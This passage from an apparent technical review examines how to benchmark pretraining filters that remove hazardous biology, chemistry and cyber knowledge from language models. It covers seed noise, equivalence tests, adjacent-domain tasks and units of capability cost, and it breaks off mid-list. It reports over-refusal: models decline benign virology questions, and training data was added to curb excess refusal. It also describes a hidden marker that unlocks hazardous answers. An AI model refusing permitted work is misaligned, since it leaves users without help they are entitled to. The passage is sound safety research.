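The paired standard error includes part of the variation between seeds. If a new seed changes the answers to a few unrelated questions, those questions appear among the disagreements. But a seed can also make a model a little better or worse at biology in general, which shifts many answers in the same direction. The formula doesn't account for such shifts because it treats the questions as independent. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seeds and found that more pairs differed significantly than the formula predicts on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge,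 and fewer on HellaSwag.

*ReScraper* (2026), a paper about cleaning web text, trained a model of 400 million parameters five times on each of two corpora. The models' average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of about 0.004 between seeds. With only one model trained on each corpus, the difference in scores would have to exceed about 0.010, or one percentage point, to stand out from this variation. Five runs on each corpus reduce the threshold to about half a point. The actual difference was 1.2 points, and the worst run on the better corpus still beat the best run on the other. Many of the capability costs reported for filters are smaller than this 1.2-point difference.

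Larger models take so much compute to train that researchers can rarely repeat a run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior (2026)* tests whether a preliminary stage of training on artificial data helps a language model. Its main results come from single runs, because the experiments at 3 billion parameters alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. For the most important setting, the researchers trained three models with the preliminary stage and three with each alternative, and compared them in pairs that shared a seed. On one measure, how well the model could repeat earlier text word for word, the preliminary stage improved the loss by 0.033 on average but made it worse by 0.014 for one of the three seeds, so anyone who had run only that seed would have concluded that it hurt.

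Sharing a seed between the filtered model and its baseline may not reduce the noise much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models on 200 million tokens, five for each kind of randomness. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did, so varying either one alone produced nearly as much variation as varying both. A filter necessarily changes which documents the model sees and when, so giving both models the same starting weights would probably leave most of the noise.

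These figures don't transfer directly to a 7-billion-parameter model with far more training. Fine-tuning can be noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions. The paper had been comparing recipes on differences too small for its experiment to detect. The variation for a pretraining filter depends on the model and the test, which is a reason to measure it on each benchmark.

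An experimenter can roughly estimate the seed noise from a single training run, which takes less compute than training several models. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. They also tested each model at many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The tests on which scores varied most between the last few checkpoints tended to be the ones on which scores varied most between seeds (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Averaging a model's score over its last few checkpoints also removes some of the noise.

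Most of the released Deep Ignorance models come with intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers could try this without training anything. The estimate might be too low, though, because the learning rate falls to zero during annealing and the last checkpoints may barely differ.

Heineman and colleagues also found that it can help to replace accuracy with bits per byte of text, a form of loss computed from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They divided the spread of scores among models trained on different corpora by the noise between checkpoints. For MMLU, this ratio rose from 9.8 with accuracy to 35.9 with bits per byte. Accuracy misses cases where a model becomes slightly less sure of a fact but doesn't change its answer. The choice of measure matters for a benchmark that trains small models, because models of up to about a billion parameters often do no better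 than guessing on multiple-choice tests, in which case accuracy can't show a loss of capability.

### Testing for equivalence

Developers who want to claim that a filter does no harm worth worrying about can support that claim with an equivalence test, but not with an ordinary significance test, even with enough questions and seeds. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest capability loss they would regard as negligible. They then test whether they can reject two possibilities, that the filtered model is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin. If they can reject both, they can call the models equivalent within that margin. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

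An equivalence test makes a claim of no harm harder to support when the experiment is noisy, which gives researchers a reason to use enough questions. On the 454 biology questions, the 90% interval for a typical pair of models extends 3.9 points either side of the observed difference. Even if the two models had identical scores, researchers could not claim that they were equivalent within 2 points. That claim would require at least 1,700 questions, and more if the scores differed.

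Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used such a test on a filter. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict letters that the training program has hidden, and its loss is measured in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences. They filtered it in four ways, each stricter than the next:

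| Filter | Proteins removed | Sequences removed | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Tier 2 | Those from virus families that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Those from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

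The researchers trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models at the largest size. Every model had the same training budget of about 315 billion tokens. They didn't replace the removed sequences, so the filtered models made slightly more passes over the remaining data.

On 3,000 non-viral proteins held out from training, filtering changed the average loss by at most 0.008 nats in either direction at any model size. The change was statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 0.02 nats. On viral proteins, the filters reduced capability, as intended, and the effect grew with model size. The next table gives the results for the tier 1 filter. Its last column shows the change in rank correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

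| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The gap grew because larger unfiltered models learned much more about viral proteins, while filtered models improved more slowly. For non-viral mutations, filtering made almost no difference. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

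A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. The filter caused an increase of 0.006 nats on viral proteins in the smallest model. This increase is highly significant (p = 4 × 10⁻³⁵) because the researchers compared the two models on the same 5,161 sequences and the difference was very consistent. But it would also pass the equivalence test with the 0.02-nat margin, so it is negligible by the standard the study set for non-viral proteins.

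The claim of equivalence therefore depends on the margin, and the researchers don't explain why they chose 0.02 nats. One way to judge the margin is to compare it with the effect of longer training. The original 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model, whose design the researchers copied, was trained for more than three times as many steps as their unfiltered model. Its loss on non-viral proteins was 0.042 nats lower, although some of the test sequences may have been in its training data. The margin is about half of that gap, so it isn't trivially small. But the observed changes were well inside it, so the researchers could have claimed equivalence within a narrower margin.

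The tests also account only for variation in the choice of proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter, and they acknowledge that this weakens their comparisons between sizes. The growth of the viral gap is still convincing, because the gap rose at every step across five separately trained pairs of models. Chance alone would put five numbers in rising order only once in 120 times.

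Small differences on non-viral proteins are less reliable. In a third task, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, the tier 1 filter improved the non-viral results by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 points at 3 billion, both highly significant across proteins. But at 650 million parameters, the four filters' effects ranged from a loss of 0.57 points to that gain of 0.73. There is no clear reason why removing a few per cent of the data or less would help in one case and hurt in another, so much of this range may be variation between training runs. Benchmark developers who want to claim equivalence should repeat at least the baseline with several seeds and widen the interval accordingly.

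The non-viral average could also hide worse performance in the adjacent domain. Tier 0 removed about 1.9 million non-viral proteins, or about 3.9% of the collection, because they resembled viral ones. That is more than four times the number of viral proteins it removed. If these proteins made up the same share of the test set, an increase of 0.1 nats on them alone would raise the non-viral average by only 0.004 nats, and the filtered model would still count as equivalent to its baseline.

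## Choosing tasks that reveal collateral removal

The benign text that a filter removes mostly shares words and subjects with the text it targets. Tests on subjects far from the target therefore miss most of the capability loss, and averaging over many tests makes the loss look smaller.

Filtering can affect some proteins much more than others, as Maiwald and colleagues found with viral proteins. They split their viral test proteins into five groups, and the effect was largest for proteins from viruses that infect humans but are not pathogens of special concern. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss across the virus families with at least 20 test sequences. When the model predicted the effects of mutations, the filter lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses and by 0.124 across all viral tests. The researchers wanted this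 damage, but unwanted damage could be just as concentrated, and an average over all non-viral proteins could hide it.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how much removing knowledge of a target topic also damages knowledge of related topics. They studied unlearning in finished models, but the same questions would work for a filtered model. They started from 584 topics in WMDP-Bio and retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions on each article, producing 352,961 different questions. All eight unlearning methods lowered accuracy most on the most similar articles, and the loss generally shrank as the articles became less similar to the topic. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had relied on MMLU and reported very little loss.

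For influenza B, the closest ten or so articles cover other influenza viruses. Viral pneumonia ranks in the first 50, herd immunity and DNA sequencing rank between 250 and 500, and later articles are unrelated to the topic. Rinberg and colleagues also asked paid volunteers which of two articles was closer to a topic. The volunteers agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was very close and the other distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant. This supports sorting tasks into a few broad bands, but not ranking them finely.

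### Three rings of tasks

Three bands, or rings, are enough for most purposes. The table shows what they might contain for a biosecurity filter.

| Ring | Example tasks | Likely reason for a drop | What the ring can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | Immunology, vaccine production, diagnosing infections, routine laboratory methods | The filter took benign text that resembled the target | Damage to training as a whole |
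| Same broad field | School and college biology, general medicine | The filter reached well beyond the target, or the field builds on what it removed | Losses in specialised subjects |
| Unrelated | Law, history, everyday reasoning | The model had less training, or poorer text | Nearly all collateral removal |

A drop in all three rings suggests a general problem, such as too much repeated text, while a drop in the adjacent ring alone points to collateral removal. If the unrelated ring improves while the adjacent ring gets worse, the training time saved by filtering probably went to other subjects.

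O'Brien and colleagues tested the two outer rings of this division but not the adjacent one, because their biology questions cover only school and college courses.

Subject matter doesn't perfectly predict what a filter will remove, as the basketball article in Deep Ignorance showed. Organisers could place tasks more accurately by running several filters over benign textbooks and counting how many passages each one removes. If most filters remove a large part of an immunology textbook, immunology belongs in the adjacent ring. Basing the ring on a single entrant's filter would be unfair to that entrant.

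Some loss of capability on subjects close to the hazardous one is unavoidable. Virology helps a model understand vaccines, so even a filter that removed only hazardous text might lower the model's score on vaccine questions. A benchmark can compare filters by the size of this loss, but zero loss isn't a realistic target.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested two of the three rings directly. They trained models of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to keep out biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels, and each article got only its highest-scoring topic. The researchers then measured the loss on three sets of held-out articles:

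- biology, the target
- medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which they considered closest to biology
- culture, geography, and history and society

The study compared two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on the three neighbouring topics, because a medical article may teach some biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so more of their training was on the remaining topics.

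The study mainly proposes an alternative to filtering called selective gradient masking. The model trains on all the text, but the researchers reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. When the model trains on a biology article, the training program adjusts only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles can adjust all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of biology. They argue that this method copes with labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the model still tends to store biology from mislabelled articles in the reserved weights.

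Shilov and colleagues plotted each training run as a curve of checkpoints, with loss on the text they wanted to keep on the horizontal axis and loss on biology on the vertical axis. A half-trained model is bad at biology and everything else, so a high biology loss alone doesn't show that a method removed biology knowledge selectively. Reading the curves at the same horizontal position compares models that are equally good at the knowledge worth keeping, and the higher curve at that position has the better tradeoff.

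Selective gradient masking had the highest curve in both comparisons, but the order of the two filters depended on the subjects on the horizontal axis. The strict filter did better than the weak one for culture, geography and history, but worse for medicine, chemistry and the environment. A benchmark that tested only general knowledge would therefore have ranked the strict filter above the weak one, even though the strict filter removed three whole fields of benign science.

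Shilov and colleagues converted each model's final loss into a compute penalty, the share of its training compute that the baseline could have done without and still reached the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the baseline.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
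| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point over the weak filter, but it raised the penalty on the neighbouring fields by 60 points. Even the weak filter did some damage there, but a benchmark that averaged that filter's penalties on the two benign sets would show −1.5%, which looks like a small improvement.

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with military topics as the target, and history, biography and transport as the neighbours. The pattern was similar, so it isn't peculiar to biology. None of the test sets in the biology experiment covered physics, mathematics, engineering or computing, although Wikipedia's classifier has a topic for each, so the results don't show whether losing biology made the model worse at science in general. The models are also very small, and the researchers present the work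 as a proof of concept.

### Where virology belongs

Shilov and colleagues took their boundary from Wikipedia's topic labels. With other tests, researchers have to draw the boundary themselves, and they have classified MMLU's virology questions in three different ways.

O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their benign set because it overlaps with the hazard. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They count virology in that target domain, along with five medical subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, so for them a low virology score is a success. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, count virology as useful knowledge that a safe model should keep.

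Lee and colleagues keep the hazardous text in the data. They continue training an existing chat model on biology papers, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The provider never gives the public the marker, so ordinary users should get refusals. The model keeps the knowledge, but it also refuses some harmless questions. This method would not protect a model with published weights, but it raises the same problem of deciding what counts as harmless.

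Their measure of utility is a weighted average of MMLU's biology, virology and non-STEM questions, but they don't specify the weights. In the main experiment, on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their method lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9% and utility from 79.7% to 74.2%, which is 93% of the original. Training the model only to refuse lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 1.9%, but utility dropped to 47.9%. The strongest unlearning method kept utility at 72.7% with a WMDP-Bio score of 22.9%. Their method reduced utility more in some other models, to about 78% of the original for both the smallest Qwen2.5 model and Llama 3.1 8B.

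For a separate test of how the model would behave in deployment, Lee and colleagues list each subject's score, so it is possible to work out how the placement of virology changes the result:

| Test | Original model | After training, no marker | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 79.2% | 10.1% | −69.1 |
| MMLU biology | 89.6% | 66.4% | −23.2 |
| MMLU virology | 53.6% | 45.2% | −8.4 |
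| MMLU non-STEM | 79.4% | 89.2% | +9.8 |

The next table uses these published scores. Where it combines two tests, it gives them equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration.

| Placement of virology | Cost in benign biology | Fall in hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 23.2 points | 69.1 points |
| Part of the target | 23.2 points | 38.8 points |
| Benign, averaged with biology | 15.8 points | 69.1 points |
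| Benign, as the only adjacent test | 8.4 points | 69.1 points |

The same model's capability loss can therefore be 8.4 or 23.2 points, and its safety gain can shrink by nearly half. Lee and colleagues calculate their main tradeoff score with virology as the only adjacent test, and in this case that choice gives the smallest loss.

Accuracy fell less on virology than on general biology, even though virology is closer to the hazard and the model refused virology questions slightly more often (25.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for biology). This is because the original model got nearly half of the virology questions wrong, and refusing a question that the model would have got wrong doesn't lower accuracy. The model refused about 42 of the 166 virology questions, but its number of correct answers fell by only 14.

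The non-STEM gain can also hide the loss in biology. The equally weighted average of the three benign tests falls by only 7.3 points. The gain probably comes from the fine-tuning data, which included several thousand multiple-choice questions and would have made the model more familiar with the format. The same model with the marker supplied is a fairer baseline because it has had the same training. It scored 84.9% on biology, 53.6% on virology and 89.1% on non-STEM subjects. Against this baseline, accuracy falls by 18.5 points in biology and 8.4 in virology, and the non-STEM gain almost disappears.

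MMLU's virology questions may also be a poor test whichever category they are placed in. Lee and colleagues list separate scores for three original models, and all three scored 23 to 27 points lower on virology than on WMDP-Bio, which is supposed to be more advanced. Errors in the answer key could explain this. A better solution would be a new set of benign virology questions, with experts checking both the answers and the hazards. Until one exists, a benchmark should report virology separately so that readers can include or exclude it.

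### Requirements for a good task

A benign task must test harmless knowledge, so its questions can't be chosen simply by how close they are to the target. In RippleBench, the nearest article to the 2001 anthrax attacks is about turning anthrax into a weapon, and a developer would be glad to see a filtered model fail on it. If anyone would count a wrong answer as evidence that the filter had worked, the question should be moved to the hazard tests or left out of both sets.

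The unfiltered model must also score well above guessing at the size the benchmark uses. If it gets 30% on a four-option test, a filter can lower the score by only about 5 points before it reaches guessing. With 454 questions, that is barely more than the smallest significant drop for a typical pair of models, so the model could lose everything it knew about the subject and the result might still look like noise. The guessing level may also differ from 25%. In RippleBench, the correct answer is option C for 44.1% of the questions, so a model that always chose C would score well above 25% without knowing the subject.

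A task needs enough questions to keep the sampling error small, but adding questions doesn't always help. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's subjects by signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between models with the random variation during training. The best 16 subjects together had a higher ratio than all 57. When only those 16 were used, smaller models' scores also matched larger models' scores slightly more often on which of two training corpora was better. Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason. In 20 of the subjects, at least 5% of the questions contain errors, and half of those subjects were among the 20 noisiest.

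Choosing tasks for a filter benchmark by this ratio alone would be risky. Heineman and colleagues calculated it from models trained on different general-purpose corpora, which might contain similar amounts of immunology. An immunology test could then have a low ratio and still be the best test of a biosecurity filter. Organisers should use the ratio to choose among tasks in the same ring, not to decide which rings to keep.

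### Over-filtered models as positive controls

Even a task that meets all these requirements may not detect the loss that matters. Laboratories guard against this with a positive control, a sample known to contain the substance they are testing for. If the test comes back negative, the test is faulty. For a filter benchmark, the equivalent is a model trained on data from which the organisers have deliberately removed too much, such as all the text on immunology and infectious disease. A task in the adjacent ring should show a clear drop for this model. If it doesn't, a good score on that task is only weak evidence that an ordinary filter has preserved adjacent knowledge.

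The strict filter of Shilov and colleagues can serve as a positive control, although they didn't design it as one. It removed all the articles labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, and the loss on those subjects rose by the equivalent of 67% of the training compute, so measuring that loss does detect the removal. The test on culture, geography and history doesn't detect it, because the over-filtered model did better on that test than the baseline.

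The tier 0 filter of Maiwald and colleagues, which also removed non-viral proteins that resembled viral ones, is another candidate for the control. It barely changed the average loss on non-viral proteins, so the control would need a test set containing only the virus-like ones.

Lee and colleagues' results include a rough control for virology. The model they trained only to refuse declined 97 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 33 for their own method. Virology accuracy also fell when they placed the hazard marker before a larger share of sentences. The virology test, though flawed, can therefore detect severe over-refusal, but it may not detect a modest loss of knowledge after filtering.

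A single extreme control shows only that a task's score falls when the loss is extreme. Training controls with a quarter, half and all of a field's benign text removed would show how much must be removed before the score changes. Rathi and Radford did something similar when they varied their filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At DataComp-LM's smallest scale, the three controls would take only about 78 GPU-hours, and the organisers could train them once and use them to check every new task. They should also train a model on data with the same amount of text removed at random, to separate the effect of losing immunology from the effect of losing text.

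### Task formats for small models

Small models make these controls affordable, but they do badly on ordinary exams. Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice tests on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters and found the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly until the researchers switched to a corpus with more educational text. A benchmark has four main formats to choose from:

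| Format | What the tester measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | The share of correct choices | Small models are often close to guessing |
| Answer likelihood | The probability that the model gives to the correct answer's text | The score can fall because the wording is unfamiliar |
| Text loss | How well the model predicts ordinary text from the field | The link to practical ability is uncertain |
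| Free answers | The quality of the model's written replies | The model needs extra training and the tester needs a reliable judge |

The best evidence for answer likelihood comes from Heineman and colleagues, who measured it in bits per byte of the correct answer. They calculated signal-to-noise ratios for 1-billion-parameter models and checked how often 150-million-parameter models gave the same ranking of two training corpora as the larger models. In the table, the usual score is accuracy for the first two tests and the share of programs that run correctly for the last two.

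| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, likelihood | Same order, usual score | Same order, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

Likelihood helps most on tasks that small models can hardly do. A model that can't write a working program may still give the correct program a higher probability than another model does. Likelihood improved the agreement between small and large models on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, but not on PIQA.

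None of those corpora came from a safety filter, though, and filtering can make likelihood scores harder to interpret. A model that has rarely seen immunological terms will give a low probability to any answer that contains them, right or wrong. Its likelihood score could fall even if it still ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. Cloze evaluation partly avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the options. Reporting both scores would help to separate unfamiliar wording from lost knowledge, and it takes almost no extra computation because both use the same probabilities.

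Text loss works at any model size and gives a measurement for every token. Rathi and Radford used it for their smaller models, with biology preprints as the text closest to medicine. The test text needs cleaning because a benign article may contain passages from the target domain, which the filter is supposed to make harder to predict. Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove medical documents from their non-medical test sets, then removed individual medical tokens.

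A few very improbable tokens can also inflate the average loss. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting each model's overall probability for each token before measuring the loss. They then checked the losses token by token and found that their method had made biology text harder to predict generally.

Free-form answers are closest to what people want from a model, but they suit only the larger models in a benchmark. Rathi and Radford gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models chat training and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade their replies to common health questions. Replies from the token-filtered models were correct a tenth as often as the baseline's and coherent a quarter as often. These models showed no major loss on a set of everyday instructions with the medical questions removed. The two sets cover the target and the unrelated ring, so they don't show whether the models could still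 explain ordinary biology.

The format matters even for a large model. The 14-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues started from answered 53.6% of the virology questions correctly when it could see the options, but only 34.3% when it had to write the answer. Written answers also let the grader separate refusals from errors. The model trained only to refuse declined to answer 48.2% of the virology questions, while the model produced by the strongest unlearning method refused none but gave more wrong answers than the original model. A filtered model would probably behave more like the unlearned one, giving wrong answers about what it never learned.

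Answer likelihood and text loss should be the main measures for comparing most filters in each ring. Multiple-choice accuracy becomes useful once the baseline scores well above chance, and free-form answers are worth the effort for a few of the best filters at the largest size.

### Missing tasks for cyber and chemistry filters

Most of this evidence concerns biology and medicine. For a cybersecurity filter, the adjacent ring should include ordinary software engineering, especially the kind that deals directly with memory, networks and operating systems. No published filter study seems to have measured this.

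When Lee and colleagues applied their method to cybersecurity, they tested utility on MMLU's computer security, college computer science and non-STEM questions, but not on any programming task. The first two subjects have only 100 questions each, so the scores of a typical pair of models would have to differ by eight to ten points to be significantly different. Benign security knowledge is so similar to hazardous knowledge that the researchers had to add extra benign examples in training to stop the model from refusing too much.

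Lee and colleagues' list of keywords for practical hacking includes "malloc", "free", "printf" and "sizeof", which appear in almost any C program, as well as common processor instructions and the names of debugging tools. They used the list only to build a hazard score, but a filter that relied on such terms could mistakenly remove a large share of ordinary C code and its documentation.

HumanEval and MBPP would not fill the gap on their own, because their problems are short Python functions that rarely involve any of this. Fixing ordinary bugs in open-source C programs would be a better task. Since answer likelihood works well for programming, the tester could measure the probability a small model assigns to the correct fix instead of having the model write one.

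Chemistry has a similar gap. School and college chemistry questions, like the natural-science test that Chen and colleagues used, belong to the same broad field as chemical weapons. Covering the adjacent ring would require questions on pesticide safety, drug synthesis, industrial accidents and the treatment of poisoning.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is a possible starting point. It includes 600 benign questions across 12 fields, among them chemistry and computer science. Each one reuses the alarming words of a hazardous question but asks about defence, detection or emergency response. These questions suit the adjacent ring because a crude filter would probably remove documents that answer them. But the researchers wrote them to test whether leading chatbots refuse too readily, not to measure what a small model knows. There are also only about 50 per field, so a filter benchmark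 would need many more, with short reference answers whose likelihood a tester could measure.

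## Units of cost and the effect of model size

The same result can look large in one unit and small in another, so a benchmark needs a defined unit for capability losses as well as a set of tasks. In their study of filtering at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced harmful capability by 33%, a figure based on a drop in accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Capability costs are usually smaller than this, so their apparent size depends even more on the unit. Some also change with model size.

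### Anthropic's filter and its tests

Chen and colleagues tested six ways of scoring documents in order to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The method that uses the least compute measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous items. Another, called holdout loss, compares two language models, only one of which was trained on harmful text. If that model predicts a document much better than the other does, the document is probably harmful.

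The researchers had no labelled documents for testing these classifiers, so they had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write some. It answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. The researchers scored every classifier except the list of names by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

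Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the small classifier scanned it, either alone or together with the list of names or the prompted classifier.

The researchers then pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of examples. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP and benign ability on natural science (the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU), MMLU as a whole, maths, prose and code. Each filter gave a curve, with one point for each threshold.

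Adding the list of names brought no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier was worse, because the CBRN score rose slightly above the unfiltered model's. That classifier had done very well on synthetic documents, but Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from them. A benchmark therefore can't rank filters by classifier accuracy alone.

Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt natural science, so the researchers compared the filters on that test and chose the small classifier alone. With this filter, four of the five benign tests showed no apparent loss. Maths scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, which looks more like noise than an effect of filtering. At the chosen threshold of 0.939, the researchers found no significant drop on any benign test.

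### Percentage points and scores relative to chance

Percentage points are the simplest unit. Anthropic's filter lowered WMDP accuracy by 33.7 − 30.8 = 2.9 points. But guessing gets 25% on this four-option test, and the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above that. Chen and colleagues therefore use a relative score:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

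The score here is 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, a reduction of 33%. A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing.

The next table converts this result and three from Deep Ignorance, all for the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues, into the same units.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in points | Fall as a share of accuracy | Fall as a share of accuracy above chance |
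|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (Anthropic) | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 9% | 33% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 7.60 | 18% | 42% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.90 | 33% | 105% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 1.71 | 4% | 9% |

The strong filter lowered the multiple-choice hazard score by 2.6 times as many points as Anthropic's filter did. As a share of each unfiltered model's score above chance, the reduction was only about 1.3 times as large, because Anthropic's unfiltered model had less hazardous knowledge to lose. The 1.71-point drop in MMLU is 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. The cloze result exceeds 100% because the filtered model scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

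A relative score assumes that a model without the knowledge would score at chance. Such a model might do better by exploiting the wording of the options, as O'Brien and colleagues showed for WMDP-Bio. If a model with no hazardous knowledge could get 28% on Anthropic's test, the filter would have removed 2.9 of the 5.7 points above that baseline, or 51%, rather than 33%.

Relative scores also become unstable when the baseline is close to chance, because the denominator is small. The table shows how much a one-point change in the filtered model's accuracy would change the score on a four-option test.

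| Unfiltered accuracy | Points above chance | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 33.7% | 8.7 | 0.11 |
| 45% | 20 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 45 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 points for each of their two accuracies. If this is one standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 33% reduction is about 22% to 44%. An error of 0.4 points also changes the relative score by about 0.05, so the slight rise in CBRN score with the prompted classifier could be due to chance.

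Averaging relative scores makes this worse, because the tests nearest to chance then have the most influence. If a filter lowers the score by one point on a test where the baseline scores 27% and by one point on a test where it scores 70%, the relative costs are 50% and 2%. Their mean is 26%, and nearly all of it comes from the first test, where the unfiltered model scored barely above chance.

A sensible rule would be to report relative scores only when the baseline's margin above chance is at least ten times its standard error. Anthropic's WMDP result meets this threshold, with a margin of about 22 times the standard error. On MMLU's 454 biology questions, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the baseline would need to score about 48%. When the margin is too small, percentage points are safer, and the report should always give the baseline's accuracy beside them.

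### Loss and perplexity

Prose and code have no options to choose from, so Chen and colleagues measure perplexity, which is another way of writing the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so the researchers turn the ratio round to make it resemble their other scores:

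score = 2 − (filtered perplexity / unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.02 nats per token, perplexity rises by 2%, from 20.1 to 20.5, and the score is 0.98. For small changes, the score is roughly 1 minus the increase in loss.

A score of 1 means no change for both accuracy and perplexity, but the scales otherwise differ. An accuracy score of 0 means the model is guessing, while a perplexity score of 0 means only that perplexity has doubled, which is a loss increase of 0.69 nats. If perplexity more than doubles, the score is negative. A 0.9 for perplexity on code and a 0.9 for accuracy on MMLU are therefore different amounts of damage, even though a chart would show them at the same height. Reporting the loss increase in nats is clearer than reporting a perplexity score.

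Averaging the loss over all tokens can make a drop in specialist knowledge look small. Most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary English, which a filtered model still predicts well. If the loss on one token in twenty rises by 1 nat, the average rises by only 0.05 nats.

Loss is also a less reliable measure of capability when the training data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar capabilities, even across sizes and architectures, as long as the composition of the pretraining data is fixed. *LLMs on the Line* similarly reports that the relationship between losses on different datasets depended largely on the pretraining data and the tokenizer, and little on model size. Because filtering changes the data, two models could have the same loss on general text but differ in what they know about immunology. A benchmark that relies on loss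 therefore also needs some direct tests of ability.

### The compute ratio

Few readers have a sense of whether 0.02 nats is a lot. The compute ratio translates a loss into training effort, by finding the point in the baseline's own training at which it was as good as the filtered model is at the end. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, calculate it in four steps for each kind of text:

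1. Measure the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training.
2. Fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants.
3. Use the curve to find the step at which the unfiltered model reached the filtered model's final loss.
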